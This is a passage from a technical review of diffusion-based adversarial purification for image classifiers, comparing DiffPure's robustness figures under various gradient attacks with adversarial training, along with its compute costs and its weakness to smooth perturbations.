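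In the first tests, DiffPure was more accurate under AutoAttack than the best adversarially trained networks of the same type that used no extra data. The accuracies were 70.6% and 65.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 40.9% and 37.9% on ImageNet at 4/255 with ResNet-50. When the attack did not include the purification step, DiffPure's accuracy was 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 67.0% on ImageNet, about the same as on clean images. In a similar ImageNet test by Guesmi and Shafique, on a different network, accuracy with JPEG compression was only 14.3%.

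### Better gradients

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient through 100 or more runs of the diffusion model, and storing the intermediate values from every run, as is usual, takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead. The resulting gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on how accurately a computer solves that equation.

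Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. Under PGD with EOT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients but 46.8% with theirs. It was 81.5% under BPDA, which many researchers had considered the strongest attack on purification. AutoAttack with Lee and Kim's gradients reduced accuracy only to 63.6%, another sign that AutoAttack is a poor test of randomised defences.

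Preserving more of the input image can also leave more of the adversarial perturbation in place. GDMP, a variant of diffusion purification, guides the rebuilt image towards the input. With the guidance that kept the most detail, clean accuracy rose from 87.7% to 93.8%, but Lee and Kim's attack reduced robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also tested DiffPure. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same type of classifier.

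| Test | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 10 random draws per step | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 48.9% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 46.8% |

The two long attacks agree closely, so 70.6% was almost certainly a large overestimate. Later attackers found more problems with the gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of general attack tools against diffusion purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory costs and randomness. In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found faults in earlier attack code, including rounding errors that made the gradient calculation run the model at slightly different diffusion times from the defence. Their corrected version could average over up to 128 draws per step on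 CIFAR-10.

### Removing the perturbation or adding randomness

Nie and colleagues' results suggested that randomness mattered. When they used a reverse process that adds no fresh noise, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the random numbers the defence would use. A version with noise only in the first stage lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A version with noise in both stages kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the noise in both. They concluded that diffusion purification mainly makes the best attack direction hard to find, and can be weak at removing perturbations.

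Liu and Wei found that diffusion purification still gives some protection when the attacker knows its random noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same noise in the attack and the defence reduced accuracy under PGD from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reduced accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%. Undefended networks usually score close to zero at these perturbation sizes.

Liu and Wei also found that purification increased the average L2 distance from the original image from 1.08 to 3.64, so the purified image is usually farther from the original than the attacked one was. Most of this movement comes from the random noise. When they fixed the noise and purified many slightly different versions of one picture, the spread of the versions around their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. Each draw of noise therefore moves the whole neighbourhood of an image to a new place and shrinks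 it.

The shrinkage alone can explain roughly how much protection remains. A perturbation of length 1.08 shrinks to about 0.25. In Morimoto and colleagues' tests, minimum-distance attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network needed average lengths of 0.16 to 0.20, so 0.25 is still enough to fool the network on a typical image, but not on one farther from the boundary. This estimate is rough because Liu and Wei measured the shrinkage on random perturbations, and an attacker may find directions that shrink less.

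More noise gives more shrinkage, and accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise rises with it:

| Diffusion time | Share of a small perturbation that remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 35.3% |

Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that the model mainly shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural, and mostly preserves those that turn one plausible picture into another.

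Randomness helps the defence because the best attack direction changes with every draw of noise. Perturbations computed for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. The direction found by averaging over draws with EOT still had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best direction for a single draw. Diffusion changes the image much more than random cropping or resizing does, so an average direction can be a poor attack on any one purified image.

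A defender who keeps the random numbers secret gets this extra protection, so 23.7% understates accuracy against a single attempt. But many attackers can try more than once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing each image only once underestimates the risk from resubmission. Their attack concentrates on the random draws that are easiest to exploit instead of averaging over all of them.

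Kassis and colleagues used a similar test, which counts an attack as successful if any of several purifications leads to a wrong label. DiffBreak reduced robustness to below 17.19% in this test, which is not directly comparable with the single-attempt figures. If each purified copy of an image had an independent 84% chance of being labelled correctly, ten copies would all be labelled correctly only 17% of the time. A majority vote over several purified copies would work well in such a case, and Kassis and colleagues found that voting improved robustness, but only partly.

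### Purification and adversarial training

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a network as it learns and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Lee and Kim compared networks trained this way with DiffPure and with their own improved defence, which purifies each image eight times, starting with small amounts of noise, and combines ten such runs. For CIFAR-10, the table shows the lower of each defence's accuracies under PGD and AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network shown for CIFAR-10 is the one that scored highest on this measure. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

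| Data, budget and classifier | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Lee and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255, smaller network | 63.4% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255, larger network | 66.6% | 51.1% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5, smaller network | 78.8% | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5, larger network | 82.3% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255, ResNet-50 | 39.1% | 38.7% | 42.2% |
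| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 60.9% | 34.3% | 49.7% |

Adversarial training is clearly more robust than diffusion purification to L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Lee and Kim say that this is also true for L2 attacks, but it holds only under PGD, and AutoAttack is the stronger attack against adversarially trained networks. Comparing each defence's lower accuracy under the two attacks puts purification slightly ahead for L2. That lead is uncertain because Liu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 75.8% for DiffPure at the same L2 budget.

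The lead on ImageNet is also doubtful, because Lee and Kim used only 20 PGD steps there. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the attack on a similar ImageNet defence from 20 steps to 200 and from 10 draws to 20, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 35.3%. The adversarially trained networks in the table date from 2020 and 2021, so the table probably understates what adversarial training can achieve now.

Liu and colleagues improved purification by training the diffusion model itself on adversarial perturbations. Under their shorter attack, this raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.0% to 62.1%. A newer diffusion model with a larger classifier reached 69.6%, close to the 70.0% that Lee and Kim measured for the best adversarially trained network under PGD. The longer attack reduced the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' other retrained models by five to seven percentage points, so 69.6% is probably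 too high. On ImageNet, retraining raised accuracy under the longer attack by only half a percentage point.

Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier does not necessarily help. Nie and colleagues reported an improvement, but Lee and Kim, using a stronger attack, found that accuracy fell from 69.0% without purification to 58.2% at a diffusion time of 0.1 and 53.0% at 0.2.

### The cost of purifying an image

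On an NVIDIA V100 processor, Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.055 seconds per image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it. For an ImageNet photograph, DiffPure increased the time from 0.062 seconds to 17.14. At that speed, keeping up with a camera that records 30 frames a second would take more than 500 processors. Lee and Kim's defence takes 470 denoising steps per run on CIFAR-10, so ten runs need 4,700, compared with about 100 for DiffPure.

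Skipping steps saves time but can lower accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a smaller diffusion model, reducing the number of steps from 100 to 20 lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 81.5% and robust accuracy from 47.3% to 45.2%. With five steps, clean accuracy fell to 49.5%.

Diffusion purification also increases the computation an attacker needs. Liu and colleagues' longer attack on 1,024 ImageNet photographs took about seven days on eight processors, or roughly 1.3 processor-hours per image. This could deter someone who needs many adversarial images, but probably not someone who needs only one.

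### Attacks that nobody trained for

Advocates of purification argue that it works with an existing classifier, without retraining, and that it does not depend on knowing the attack in advance. Nie and colleagues tested the second claim on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, under two norms, and with StAdv:

| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L-infinity attacks | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
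| Adversarial training on L2 attacks | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Adversarial training is clearly weak here against unfamiliar attacks. DiffPure's figures are probably too high because they rely on adjoint gradients, but even if its StAdv accuracy fell by 24 points, as its L-infinity accuracy did in Lee and Kim's test, it would still be well above 4.8%. But the best diffusion time depended on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect may choose a poor setting.

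Kassis and colleagues then attacked diffusion purification with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, because the noise and the reverse process tend to dilute large changes to individual pixels. The attack reduced accuracy to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with a majority vote. It limits how different the image looks instead of the L-infinity or L2 size of the change, so this result can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

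*TARO* (2026) reports the same failure on CIFAR-10, with 0.0% accuracy for both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. The paper's own purifier was substantially more robust to these smooth perturbations, both when the attack targeted it directly and when the images were made to fool DiffPure. Those tests averaged over 20 random draws, as Nie and colleagues did when they first overestimated DiffPure's robustness.
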